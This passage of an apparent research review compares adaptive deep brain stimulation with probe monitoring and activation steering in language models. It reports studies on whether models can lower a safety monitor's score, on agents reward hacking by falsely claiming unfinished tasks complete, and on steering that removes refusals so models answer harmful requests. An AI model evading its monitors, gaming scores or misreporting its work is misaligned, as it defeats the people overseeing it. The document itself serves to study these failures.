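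Some patients have no usable beta signal. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 65.2 percent of patients in ADAPT-PD, the pivotal trial, had raised activity on both sides of the brain, measured over a wider band starting at 8 cycles per second. Other studies detected beta in 78 to 95 percent of patients off medication, while recordings made during surgery showed it on both sides in only 47.25 percent of 91 patients. The reviewers attribute the variation to different definitions of the band and to the after-effects of the operation.

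Beta also does not track tremor, one of the main symptoms. Leung, Simpson and Thyagarajan (2025) report in *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming* that beta stays suppressed for as long as a tremor lasts, and that a different rhythm, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, appears shortly after the tremor begins. A controller that lowers the current when beta is low could therefore withdraw treatment during a tremor. Whether beta rises or falls as symptoms worsen may also depend on the brain region. Leung and colleagues report that low-frequency beta in the globus pallidus internus was inversely correlated with slowness and stiffness.

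Sleep, movement and medication all shift beta within a day, and artefacts from heartbeats and movement can trigger or suppress stimulation. *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power* tracks beta over a longer period, in 33 patients for up to 44 months. Peak power rose during the first three months, and the distribution of beta along the electrode became more stable over time. But the frequency of the peak moved substantially in some hemispheres, so a device that reads one narrow band could lose its signal while the patient's beta remained strong. Koeglsperger and colleagues advise waiting at least about four weeks after surgery before starting adaptive stimulation, and reviewing the thresholds periodically.

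### Gamma, a signal found during stimulation

Researchers chose beta largely because of recordings made with the stimulator off. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, instead used recordings made during stimulation and did not fix a frequency band in advance. *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for a signal in the first three patients, who had five treated hemispheres between them. Each patient named the movement problem that bothered them most despite treatment. The team then recorded from the subthalamic nucleus and the surface of the brain, in the clinic and at home, at different currents and stages of medication, and looked for the signal that best predicted that problem.

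Oehrn and colleagues found a beta peak in four of the five hemispheres with the stimulator off, but beta reliably tracked symptoms in only one with the stimulator on and patients at home. The best predictor was a narrow gamma rhythm. It normally lies between 60 and 90 cycles per second, but stimulation shifts it to half the stimulation frequency, for example to 65 when the device delivers 130 pulses per second. Gamma was strong while patients had excess movement and fell by a median of 90 percent when those periods ended. It predicted symptoms with an AUC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen moment with symptoms had a 75 percent chance of getting a higher score than one without. Adding beta raised the AUC to 0.76, and they could not show that beta helped more than a randomly chosen frequency band.

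Because gamma is high when the patient moves too much, their controller lowers the current when gamma rises. The full trial, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), compared it with continuous stimulation in four men, who received both treatments in random order without being told which was on. A specialist had spent 11 to 31 months tuning the continuous settings for the first three patients, which made the comparison demanding. NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2024) reports that each man's most bothersome symptom improved by roughly 50 percent. In the first three patients, the opposite symptom did not get worse, and wrist sensors confirmed smaller swings in the two whose symptoms they could measure.

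NIH also reports that three of the four men often guessed correctly when the adaptive mode was on, and attributes this to the improvement they felt. That may be right, but the main ratings were the patients' own, and a patient who thinks he is getting the new treatment may rate it higher. A trial of four men also can't show how many patients have a usable gamma signal. *Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation as a biomarker* mentions four patients who showed no entrainment.

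Gamma is also an imperfect signal. It falls during sleep, so the controller spent about 96 percent of the night at the high current and delivered on average 35.5 percent more energy at night than continuous stimulation did. Beta falls during sleep too, so a beta controller would probably lower the current, with no better justification. *Cortico-basal oscillations index naturalistic movements during deep brain stimulation* found that the entrained rhythm also rises with ordinary movement. In *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation induces finely-tuned gamma oscillations*, Wiest, Tinkhauser and colleagues (2021) recorded 14 patients who had gone without medication overnight. In a third of them, stimulation produced gamma even though they had no excess movement, so the controller would reduce stimulation in response to a signal that the stimulation itself had created.

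Oehrn and colleagues tried to guard against this by testing candidate signals over the full range of currents the device would use. They kept signals that changed more with the patient's state than with the current. Designers of activation controllers could use almost the same test.

Mood has no signal as good as either rhythm. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe beta's relation to mood as limited and inconsistent, and adaptive stimulation for mood symptoms as exploratory. The stimulation site may be part of the difficulty. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, summarise preliminary results on stimulation sites connected to a circuit involved in depression. Stimulation there was associated with improvement in patients who were severely depressed beforehand, and with new depression in patients who had not been depressed.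 A mood controller would have to account for how depressed the patient was before stimulation as well as the current signal.

### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

The readouts in language models are easier to obtain than brain signals. Besides projections and SAE features, designers often use a linear probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activation vectors h, such as those from true and false statements. It has a weight vector w and an offset b, and its score is

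p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

A probe can be very accurate and still make a poor steering vector, because the best direction for telling two classes apart need not be the direction in which they differ. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, where the first contains the signal plus some noise and the second contains almost the same noise and no signal. A good probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are close to (1, −1), but the classes differ only along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's weights therefore changes the second entry as much as the first, even though the second has nothing to do with the behaviour.

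*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general form. If Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ_W the covariance within the classes, the standard linear classifier is

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ.

The two directions coincide only in special cases, such as when the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. The paper compares directions at equal disturbance, which it measures on neutral sentences as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering. Otherwise, a direction can look effective merely because it disrupts the model more. Directions that disturb the model equally on neutral sentences may still disturb it unequally on a particular task.

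*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as a demand for JSON against a demand for plain text, in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction that best separated the classes steered poorly and introduced refusals and repetition. An average of several probes worked much better. The study also shows that surface checks can mislead. A program that checked the form of the answers gave one setting a respectable score, although 98.3 percent of its answers were repetition loops.

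Restricting a probe to directions that strongly affect later computation can improve steering with only a small loss of accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) first identified the directions with the largest effect, then trained probes that could use only those. Median accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, while steering improved by a median of 118 percent for Gemma, 57 percent for Qwen, 23 percent for Mistral and 17 percent for Llama. But the restricted probes often did no better than the plain difference between averages, so the method mostly corrects a weakness of probes.

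*REAL* provides evidence on the other side. It measures how well each part of a transformer separates good responses from bad ones, and uses the result to decide where and how strongly to steer. On truthfulness, it achieved an average relative improvement of 20 percent over an influential earlier method. Separability may therefore be a fair guide to where a behaviour is represented, even when the separating direction is the wrong one to add.

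A direct test of a readout is to move activations along its direction and compare the effect with that of equally long moves in other directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did this with a direction that predicts whether an answer is correct. In Qwen2 7B, going from the most negative to the most positive coefficient produced a change of 9.1 percentage points on 617 held-out questions, while random and orthogonal directions had no significant effect. In all six models tested, the learned direction beat the controls by at least 4 points. The effect is modest, and nobody could have inferred its size from the classifier's accuracy.

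A readout used only as a sensor doesn't have to cause anything. A smoke detector works well enough without causing fires. The trouble starts when a controller intervenes along the direction it reads, or when its designers count a better reading as a success. Adding αv to the activations changes the probe's input to

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α w·v.

Suppose a deception probe computes w·h + b = 2, which gives a score of 0.88, and the intervention then adds −4 to that sum. The score drops to 0.12 before the model has done any further computation. Reading the probe just before the intervention avoids this for the current token, but not for later tokens, because they receive altered information through attention and follow words the model wrote under steering.

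### The same score in a different context

A readout's meaning can also change with the model's situation. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, studied a readout for reward hacking, which means raising a measurable score in ways that don't serve its purpose. They fine-tuned models on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of both, and trained a classifier on SAE features to distinguish the models trained only on harmless examples from those trained only on reward hacking. They then ran the models as agents in a text game about household tasks, which offered extra actions that exploit the scoring, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete.

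| Version of Qwen | Average reward-hack score | Share of actions that exploited the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples only | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mixture "Mix05" | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Mixture "Mix10" | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mixture "Mix50" | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Reward-hacking examples only | 0.966 | 1.9% |

A fixed threshold on this readout would flag the wrong models. The version with the highest score rarely took exploiting actions, while the version with the lowest score took them much more often than the harmless version did. Among Llama models, the version trained on reward hacking averaged 0.751 and never took an exploiting action.

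Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict each agent's next action. They scored the predictions by their improvement over random ranking in AUPRC, which measures how well a ranking puts the positive cases first. For undesirable actions in general, the improvement was 0.020 using the activation score alone and 0.102 using entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It was 0.164 using all the internal signals combined with context, such as the previous action and the number of steps taken.

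Context was less useful for the narrower class of exploiting actions. The activation score alone gained 0.109, activation with entropy 0.131, and the full set with context 0.111. An operator who inspected only the riskiest fifth of the steps, ranked by the activation score alone, would have caught 68 percent of the exploits, more than with either combination. Only 184 of the 7,322 actions were exploits, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that the best readout depends on which event the controller is meant to prevent. Subtracting the reward-hack direction at every token reduced exploitation in some of the mixed versions, while steering only when a gating score passed a threshold worked less consistently.

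A probe's score can change just because the conversation gets longer. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) had models repeat one sentence for up to 20 turns while probes for deception, immoral actions and other concepts scored it. The scores drifted by tens of points although the sentence never changed. A controller with a fixed threshold could therefore switch on or off during such a conversation for reasons unrelated to the behaviour it targets.

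### Can a language model move its own readout?

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. If language models could do the same, a model might lower a monitor's score without changing its behaviour. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported the first experiment of this kind in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They showed Llama and Qwen models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1 computed from the model's own activations along one direction. They then prompted the model to imitate a given label.

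Ji-An and colleagues conclude that monitors should read directions that are hard for models to control. In their experiments, when a model wrote its own sentence, its activations shifted towards the requested label. The shift was larger in deeper layers, in larger models, and for directions that had a clear meaning, such as a morality probe, or along which activations vary a lot. It was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, so that the model could not choose its words. Control was also imprecise. Activations along the directions with the most variance usually moved more in response to prompts aimed at other directions than to prompts aimed at those directions.

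Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model can pass this test without any access to its activations. Because the examples pair one label with kind sentences, a model can get the right score by writing another kind sentence. They therefore told four models to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only a number as feedback. Some sessions rewarded a higher probe output, some rewarded a lower one, and some displayed random numbers. In their sentiment test, the probe's output rose in all three conditions. A few differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across models and datasets. The probes averaged only 73.1 percent accuracy, so the experiment could have missed a weak ability.

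In October 2026, Baldelli and colleagues separated the two explanations more directly. One model wrote the sentences, and the score came from the activations of another model reading them. If a model had special access to its own activations, it should move its own score further than an equally skilled model could. They used 42 readouts, most designed to be hard to guess from the text, and scaled each so that 100 points covered nearly the whole normal range. Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, but each moved other models' scores by about as much. The experiment found no sign that a model has an advantage in moving its own scores.

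With the sentence fixed, a small effect remained in three of ten models. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5 27B scored 1.8 points higher when told to raise the score than when told to lower it. The gap was 1.1 points in Qwen3.6 27B, 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B, and within 0.2 points of zero in the other seven. On the safety monitors, only Qwen3.5 27B showed any control, an effect of about one point that came from raising the score. On average across the monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed. Letting the models reason first did not produce lasting control.

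So most of the apparent control comes from choosing words, and the remaining control is too small to defeat a monitor. The tests covered open models of 9 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The tested models' weights were also frozen, but Baldelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught a model to evade unseen monitors. A controller trained by reward is closer to that fine-tuned model, since it learns from thousands of trials and changes the activations directly.

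### A checklist for choosing a readout

1. Define the behaviour before choosing the signal, and measure it by other means, such as human graders or a program that the controller's training never used.
2. Follow the readout and the behaviour together through single conversations. High accuracy on a pool of unrelated prompts is no substitute, and low accuracy there is not yet a reason for rejection.
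3. Repeat that test at every strength the controller may use, including zero. Reject a readout that depends more on the strength than on the behaviour.
4. Move the activations along the readout's direction, and compare the result with random directions that disturb neutral text equally. If the behaviour doesn't respond, use the readout only as a sensor and steer along some other direction.
5. Keep a sentence the same and vary what surrounds it: the length of the conversation, the role in the prompt, the tools on offer. If the score drifts, add context to the readout or set separate thresholds.
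6. Collect cases in which the behaviour occurs and the readout stays quiet. If they have something in common, as tremor does among the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, add a second signal for them.
7. If the model can see the score or anything derived from it, run the same sessions with random scores. Only a difference between the two is evidence that the model responds to the feedback.
8. Keep one readout out of the controller's inputs and out of its reward, and check it against the first. Repeat the whole list after any update to the model, because a direction fitted to the old activations may mean something else in the new ones.

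## When does the feedback loop become unstable?

A controller can have a good readout and still do harm by responding to it too strongly or too late. Each change the controller makes affects the next reading, which in turn affects the next change, so the error, the gap between the target and the readout, can grow with every pass. Engineers call a loop stable if the error dies away after a disturbance or at least stays small. Overshoot means the readout passes its target before it settles, and oscillation means it keeps swinging from one side of the target to the other. Delay is the time between a change in the readout and the controller's response taking effect. A controller saturates when it reaches its output limit, so a bigger error no longer produces a bigger response.

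### The same gain with and without delay

Let e(t) be the error at step t, and suppose that the controller corrects a fraction k of it at each step:

e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t).

Here k is the gain. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step. A gain of 1.5 corrects too much, so the error changes sign at each step, but it also halves, and the loop settles. The loop is stable for any gain between 0 and 2.

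Now suppose that the controller acts on a reading that is one step old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−1).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, k = 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| One step of delay, k = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 |
| One step of delay, k = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 |

In the delayed loop, the controller does nothing at the first step because it has no earlier reading to act on. At step 2, the error has already dropped below zero, but the controller is still correcting the old reading of 1. It pushes the error down to −2, and the swings grow from then on.

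To find the highest safe gain, we can substitute e(t) = zᵗ, which gives z² − z + k = 0. For k above 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers of magnitude √k, so the error shrinks only if k is below 1. One step of delay therefore halves the range of stable gains. It also lowers the highest gain that avoids overshoot from 1 to 1/4.

Saturation can keep the error bounded without letting the loop settle. If the correction can't exceed 1 in either direction, the error in the delayed loop with a gain of 1.5 cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 indefinitely.

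### One threshold or two

A stimulator responds to a rise in beta with a delay, because it has to estimate beta's strength, wait long enough to be sure the rise is real (the onset time), and then ramp the current up gradually. *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* gives typical figures for devices with a single threshold. They make an estimate every 100 milliseconds, with an onset time of 200 to 500 milliseconds and a ramp of about 250 milliseconds, for a total of about 0.55 to 0.85 seconds. The brain adds a further delay. *Evolution of Control Variables and Policies for Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation* explains that beta falls further the longer stimulation lasts, which at first made it hard for researchers to separate the effects of stronger and longer stimulation.

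The single-threshold rule raises the current when beta is above the threshold and lowers it when beta is below. It has to react quickly because it is meant to cut short long bursts of beta, which are associated with worse symptoms. This speed makes it sensitive to brief disturbances in the signal. The current also tends to rise and fall continually, because stimulation lowers beta, which leads the rule to reduce the current again.

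Dual-threshold control works more slowly. The device raises the current when beta is above an upper threshold, lowers it when beta is below a lower one, and holds it steady in between. This mode is meant to follow beta as it rises and falls with each dose of medication. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, which describes the methods of the ADAPT-PD trial, gives it an onset time of 1.2 to 2 seconds, chosen to avoid false detections. The band between the thresholds keeps the current from changing repeatedly when beta hovers around a single value. But the device cannot cut short individual bursts of beta, and someone has to find two thresholds that suit the patient's beta over whole days. If both are too high or too low, the current moves to one of its limits and stays there.

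### Eight patients on dual-threshold stimulation

The clearest evidence of how often this goes wrong in practice comes from a small study in Berlin. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes moving eight patients from continuous stimulation to the commercial dual-threshold mode. Programming took between 4 and 13 visits per patient, averaging 7.8. One patient, who had only minor complaints to begin with, gave up before programming was finished because the visits were too burdensome.

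The team usually recorded beta at home for several days, then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the daytime values, as the manufacturer advises. At the first optimization visit, the current was stuck at its lower or upper limit in 6 of the 16 hemispheres. In one patient, the left side adapted well, but beta on the right side rarely fell below the lower threshold, so the current stayed high for most of the day. The team raised the thresholds on that side from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500, in the device's own units. For another patient, the team had only a short clinic recording, and the thresholds derived from it were too high, so the current stayed at its lower limit while the patient still had symptoms. In three hemispheres, beta also drifted over several days, so the team had to correct the thresholds repeatedly.

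A device stuck at a limit stops adapting and again delivers continuous stimulation, at a level the clinician intended only as an extreme.

Other problems arose while the current was following beta just as intended. Four of the eight patients had periods of dyskinesia, the involuntary movement that too much medication or stimulation can cause. Busch and colleagues suspect a loop that reinforces itself. The movement disturbs the recording, the device misreads the disturbance as high beta and raises the current, and the extra current makes the movement worse. A simple model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let m(t) be the strength of the movement and m₀ its strength without the loop:

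m(t+1) = m₀ + L m(t).

L is the product of three effects: how much a given movement raises the beta reading, how much current the device adds for that rise, and how much movement the added current causes. If L is 0.5, the movement settles at twice m₀. If L is 1.2 and m₀ is 1, the movement grows from 1 to 2.2, then 3.6, then 5.4, and stops growing only when the current reaches its upper limit.

The evidence covers only part of this loop. In one patient, the team confirmed that the rise in beta power during walking was mostly an artefact, and they saw the current rise as the patient walked and fall afterwards, but they did not follow an episode of dyskinesia through the whole loop. Their three remedies nevertheless fit the model well. They took the signal for both sides from the right hemisphere, where movement disturbed it less, and lengthened the onset time to 3.6 seconds so that brief artefacts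 would not trigger a response. They also lowered the upper limit of the current, which leaves L unchanged but stops the growth sooner. The longer onset time adds delay, which is acceptable in a loop designed to follow medication over hours but would defeat the purpose of one designed to shorten bursts. For future devices, Busch and colleagues suggest rejecting outlying readings automatically and mounting the pulse generator on the skull, where it may pick up fewer artefacts.

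Once programming was complete, seven patients rated themselves at home for about two weeks in each mode. Average well-being was higher in the adaptive mode, rising from 5.92 to 6.73 points. General movement improved from 5.47 to 6.20, just short of statistical significance. Dyskinesia was unchanged on average, but it was significantly better in one patient and significantly worse in two. Six of the original eight patients stayed on adaptive stimulation. Some of the benefit may come from expectation and care, because the patients knew which mode they were in, nobody randomised the order, and the patients had just had many visits to set up the adaptive mode. The evidence for the programming problems is stronger than the evidence for the benefits, because the devices recorded the problems.

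### Steering with layers as time

Steering methods use the mathematics of feedback, but a step in their loops is not always a step in time. In the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) steering of Nguyen and colleagues, each step is one layer of the model.

The error at layer k, r(k), is the usual difference between average activations on two sets of training prompts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector is

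u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)].

The program adds u(k) to the activations of the undesired set, runs the next layer on the result, measures the remaining difference, and repeats these steps through the last layer. The loop is closed only during this computation, since the vectors stay fixed once computed.

A purely proportional correction shrinks as the error shrinks, so some error must remain to produce a correction that balances the disturbance each layer adds. The integral term removes this remaining error by adding to the correction for as long as any error is left. But by the time the error reaches zero, the accumulated correction is large and carries the activations past the target. The derivative term reduces this overshoot by weakening the correction when the error is falling fast.

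Nguyen and colleagues prove a condition for stability. They write the average error as

e(k+1) = A(k) [e(k) − u(k)] + w(k),

where the matrix A(k) describes how layer k transforms a small change and w(k) collects everything the matrix leaves out. Suppose that no layer enlarges a change more than M times, and that with the proportional term each layer shrinks the error at least to a fraction q of its size. The loop is then stable if q + M·Kᵢ < 1. With q = 0.7 and M = 2, for example, the integral gain has to be below 0.15. "Stable" here means that limited disturbances cause limited errors. The integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that a change to the layer's input could have produced, and the rest remains.

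In experiments on a randomly initialised 150-layer model, the proportional controller settled at an offset, as expected. Adding the integral term removed the offset after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot. In trained models, combining a high integral gain with a low proportional gain made the results worse, and a small derivative gain of 0.01 to 0.05 corrected this. Trained models usually have far fewer than 150 layers (Gemma 2 2B has 26), so a guarantee about the long-run error is less useful for them, and an overshoot near the last layer goes straight into the output.

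*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) describes linear-quadratic steering, which also treats layers as steps but measures the error during inference.

1. Before deployment, the program computes for each layer a direction vₖ between desired and undesired prompts, and the distance μₖ between their averages. The target for the readout is β*ₖ = λμₖ, where the user chooses λ.
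2. It approximates each layer by a matrix that describes how small changes around a typical desired activation pass through that layer.
3. It solves an optimisation problem with two penalties, one on the distance from the target activations and one on the size of the intervention. It works from the last layer back to the first, so that the gain matrix Kₖ of each layer takes into account what later layers will do to the change.
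4. During inference it reads the activation zₖ of the latest token and adds uₖ = (β*ₖ − vₖ·zₖ) Kₖvₖ.

The gains are fixed, but the controller recomputes the error in brackets as the model runs. For each new token, it starts again at the first layer and carries over no error from earlier tokens.

The guarantee is an upper limit on the tracking error that combines the initial deviation with the mismatch between the real layers and their linear approximations, both as passed on by later layers. This limit shrinks from layer to layer only if the steered layers reduce deviations strongly enough. The proof assumes that the layers are smooth and that the mismatch grows at most with the square of the deviation. Skifstad and colleagues estimated the constant in the second assumption from sampled runs, and their estimated bound held in all ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B. The method also reuses one matrix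 per layer for all prompts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, matrices from different prompts scored about 0.8 in early and late layers but only around 0.5 in the middle ones, even for prompts on the same subject. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where many steering methods intervene.

The method works well as a controller, reducing toxic continuations in Gemma 2 2B from 4.16 to 0.18 percent, compared with 0.86 percent for PID steering in the same test. But controlling a feature well does not guarantee control of the model's behaviour. Skifstad and colleagues also used the method to suppress refusal on 104 harmful requests, all of which Gemma 2 9B had refused. Steering eliminated refusal phrases, but the model gave harmful answers to only 14.4 percent of the requests. It neither refused nor complied with the rest. When the controller acted on all token positions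 instead of only the last one, the share of harmful answers rose to 76.9 percent, while the refusal score stayed at zero.

An operator who monitored only refusals would have missed a fivefold difference in harmful answers between two settings. Stability also does not depend on whether the controller's target is desirable. When Nguyen and colleagues used their controller to steer Llama 3.1 8B from refusal towards compliance, the model answered 94.85 percent of harmful test requests.

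### Steering with tokens as time

A feedback loop across tokens is harder to analyse because everything the model writes becomes part of its input and can influence the answer hundreds of tokens after the steering stops.

Eshraghi and colleagues give a stability condition for their controller, which decides at each token how likely it is to steer. They assume that the standardised readout ŝ follows

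ŝ(t+1) = φ ŝ(t) + (1 − φ) b + g m(t) + noise.

Here φ measures how much of the readout carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering, m(t) is 1 if the controller steers and 0 if it doesn't, and g is the effect of steering once. The controller has a proportional gain κₚ, a gain κᵢ on the fading average of past errors, and an update rate β for that average. With a = φ − gκₚ, the loop is stable if

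0 ≤ a < 1 and gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β.

Suppose φ is 0.6 and g is 0.5. The first condition allows κₚ up to 1.2, above which the proportional response alone could turn an error into one of the opposite sign. With κₚ = 0.4, κᵢ can go up to 2.8 if the controller has no memory (β = 1), or up to 53 if it has a memory of about ten tokens (β = 0.1).

At a gain of 53, an average error of 0.02 standard deviations is enough to move the steering probability from 0 to 1. The proof holds only while the probability stays strictly between those values, so this controller would saturate and lose its guarantee long before its gain reached the theoretical limit. Some error also remains at any permitted gain, because a fading average discounts old errors and so never accumulates a large enough correction to remove a constant one. Eshraghi and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to the linear model, not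 to the full process of writing text. A user would have to estimate φ and g for each model and target, and hope that they stay roughly the same across different kinds of text.

Steering can also be too weak to have any effect, which is the opposite of saturation. *Closing the Loop* uses a PID controller to adjust the steering strength at each generated step of a piece of music. The model's sparse autoencoder keeps only its strongest features, so weak steering falls below the cut-off and is lost. The controller's integral term accumulates error until the steering is strong enough to pass the cut-off. This allowed smooth changes of pitch and note length with less steering. However, it can also cause overshoot, because the steering strength by then reflects a long history of errors rather than the present one.

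In robot models, a step can also be a moment of physical movement. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that constant steering at a coefficient of 20 cut task success from 71.37 percent to 27.37 percent when used to raise the arm, and to 1.8 percent when used to speed it up. The researchers therefore capped their PID controller's output at 20. For speed, they used a proportional gain of 4 and a target of 30 centimetres per second, which was faster than the unsteered robot ever moved. The unsteered arm averaged about 14 centimetres per second, so the error would be 16 and the proportional term 64, more than three times the cap. The controller would then have stayed at its cap and failed as constant steering did. But task success was 72.5 percent, so the errors were probably entered in metres per second, which would make the steering very weak. The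 arm's average speed barely changed, which fits that explanation, and if the controller hardly acted, the high success rate is poor evidence that it controls the robot well.

Feedback can fail to converge even when it is given through ordinary conversation. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) asked three small language models for a story with a given degree of formality. After each attempt, it told the model the requested formality, the formality measured by a scoring program, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Over five turns, the scores often overshot the target, most visibly in the two models that could reach the whole range of formality after seeing a few examples. The experiment did not change activations, but it suggests that a language model's response to a correction need not be proportional to the correction, contrary to what the linear theories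 assume.

### When the model corrects itself

Sometimes a model counteracts the steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while strengthening an SAE feature unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt was a reasonable explanation of probability, apart from a stray reference to optics, even though the steering continued throughout. McKenzie and colleagues call this behavior Endogenous Steering Resistance (ESR).

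Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered trials. It succeeded, meaning its last attempt was better than its first, in 3.8 percent of all steered trials. The four smaller models succeeded in less than 1 percent. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. When the prompt told the large model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting, restarts rose to 31.7 percent and successes to 14.8 percent. These figures count only corrections stated in the text, so they exclude any silent recoveries. They also come from one steering strength per feature, chosen to spoil the first attempt without making it incoherent. In a separate test over a range of strengths, recovery was most common slightly below that level, while stronger steering produced repetition instead.

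Reading the off-topic words seems to be enough to make the model restart its answer, without any special sense of its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered answer. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of its corrections succeeded. The steered model restarted in only 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded.

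It is harder to explain why the model stays on the subject after correcting itself. Steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no text before them and 30.4 after a relevant passage as long as the model's correction. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5, so recent relevant text accounts for about half of the recovery. The model's own wording may be a better reminder than the substitute passage, or some internal process may be helping. Zeroing 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, while zeroing random features did not reduce successful recoveries.

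For a controller, this resistance acts like a second feedback loop with a different target. Suppose that the controller pulls a readout x towards 1 with gain k, while the model pulls it back towards 0 with gain n:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k [1 − x(t)] − n x(t).

If the controller has gain k and the language model's resistance has gain n, the readout can settle only at k/(k + n), short of the controller's target, and the loop is stable only if k + n is below 2. A controller gain of 1.5, which is stable without resistance, becomes unstable once n exceeds 0.5. Real resistance is less regular and comes in rare, sudden restarts, but this simplified case shows why a controller tested on text that provokes no resistance could become unstable on text that does. An integral term makes the problem worse because it keeps increasing the force while the readout is short of the target.

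None of the stability results above covers a controller trained by reward. Training determines how such a controller responds to an error, and the response can differ from one activation to the next. None of these studies trains such a controller on a model that is known to resist, so we can only infer what it would learn. The experiments suggest several possibilities.

The mildest risk is that the controller would learn to steer less. The robot study trained a second controller by reward, with a large bonus for completing the task. On the main benchmark, success in the speed experiments rose to 76.12 percent, nearly five points above the unsteered robot, but average speed stayed at about 14 centimetres per second. This outcome isn't inevitable, since in a second set of tasks the same method raised both success and speed, the latter from 16.9 to 21.4. But the main benchmark shows that a controller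 can collect most of its reward without achieving the part of its task that is harder to steer.

If the reward depended mainly on the readout, training could instead favour a controller that keeps the model from correcting itself. The controller might steer so strongly from the first token that the model never recovers, or it might find changes that move the readout without producing the conspicuous words that trigger a restart. It might also learn to suppress the features involved in self-correction, if its actions allow that. This last strategy would be the most worrying because the unsteered model used the same kind of restart to recover from a bad opening, so suppressing it could also leave the model less able to correct mistakes unrelated to steering.

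## What side effects do changes to activations have?

A controller can keep its loop stable and reach its target but still do damage, because whatever it acts on has other functions. The longest record of such side effects comes from brain stimulation, which relieves stiffness and tremor but in some patients also slurs speech or causes movements they can't control. Experiments on language models have found comparable effects. For instance, a vector that makes a model format its answers better can also make it answer harmful requests it used to refuse.

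### Slurred speech, unwanted movement and changes of mood

Some risks of DBS come from the surgery. *Symptomatic Treatment of Extrapyramidal Hyperkinetic Movement Disorders* reports rates of 1 percent for bleeding inside the skull and 1 to 9 percent for infection, and neither has a counterpart in a model. The side effects of the current are more relevant here. They arise mainly when the current spreads beyond its target to nearby fibres with a different function, or when it stays within the target but stimulates it too strongly.

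*Exploring the relationship between dystonia and STN-DBS in Parkinson's disease* (Remore, Gagliardi and colleagues, 2025) describes side effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Current that spreads sideways from the nucleus reaches fibres running from the cortex to the spinal cord and makes muscles on the other side of the body contract. Current that spreads towards the midline reaches a nerve that moves the eye and causes double vision. Surgeons can test for these effects during the operation. Doctors attribute dyskinesia that begins weeks later to overstimulation of the nucleus itself, and it usually improves when they lower the voltage or use a higher contact on the electrode.

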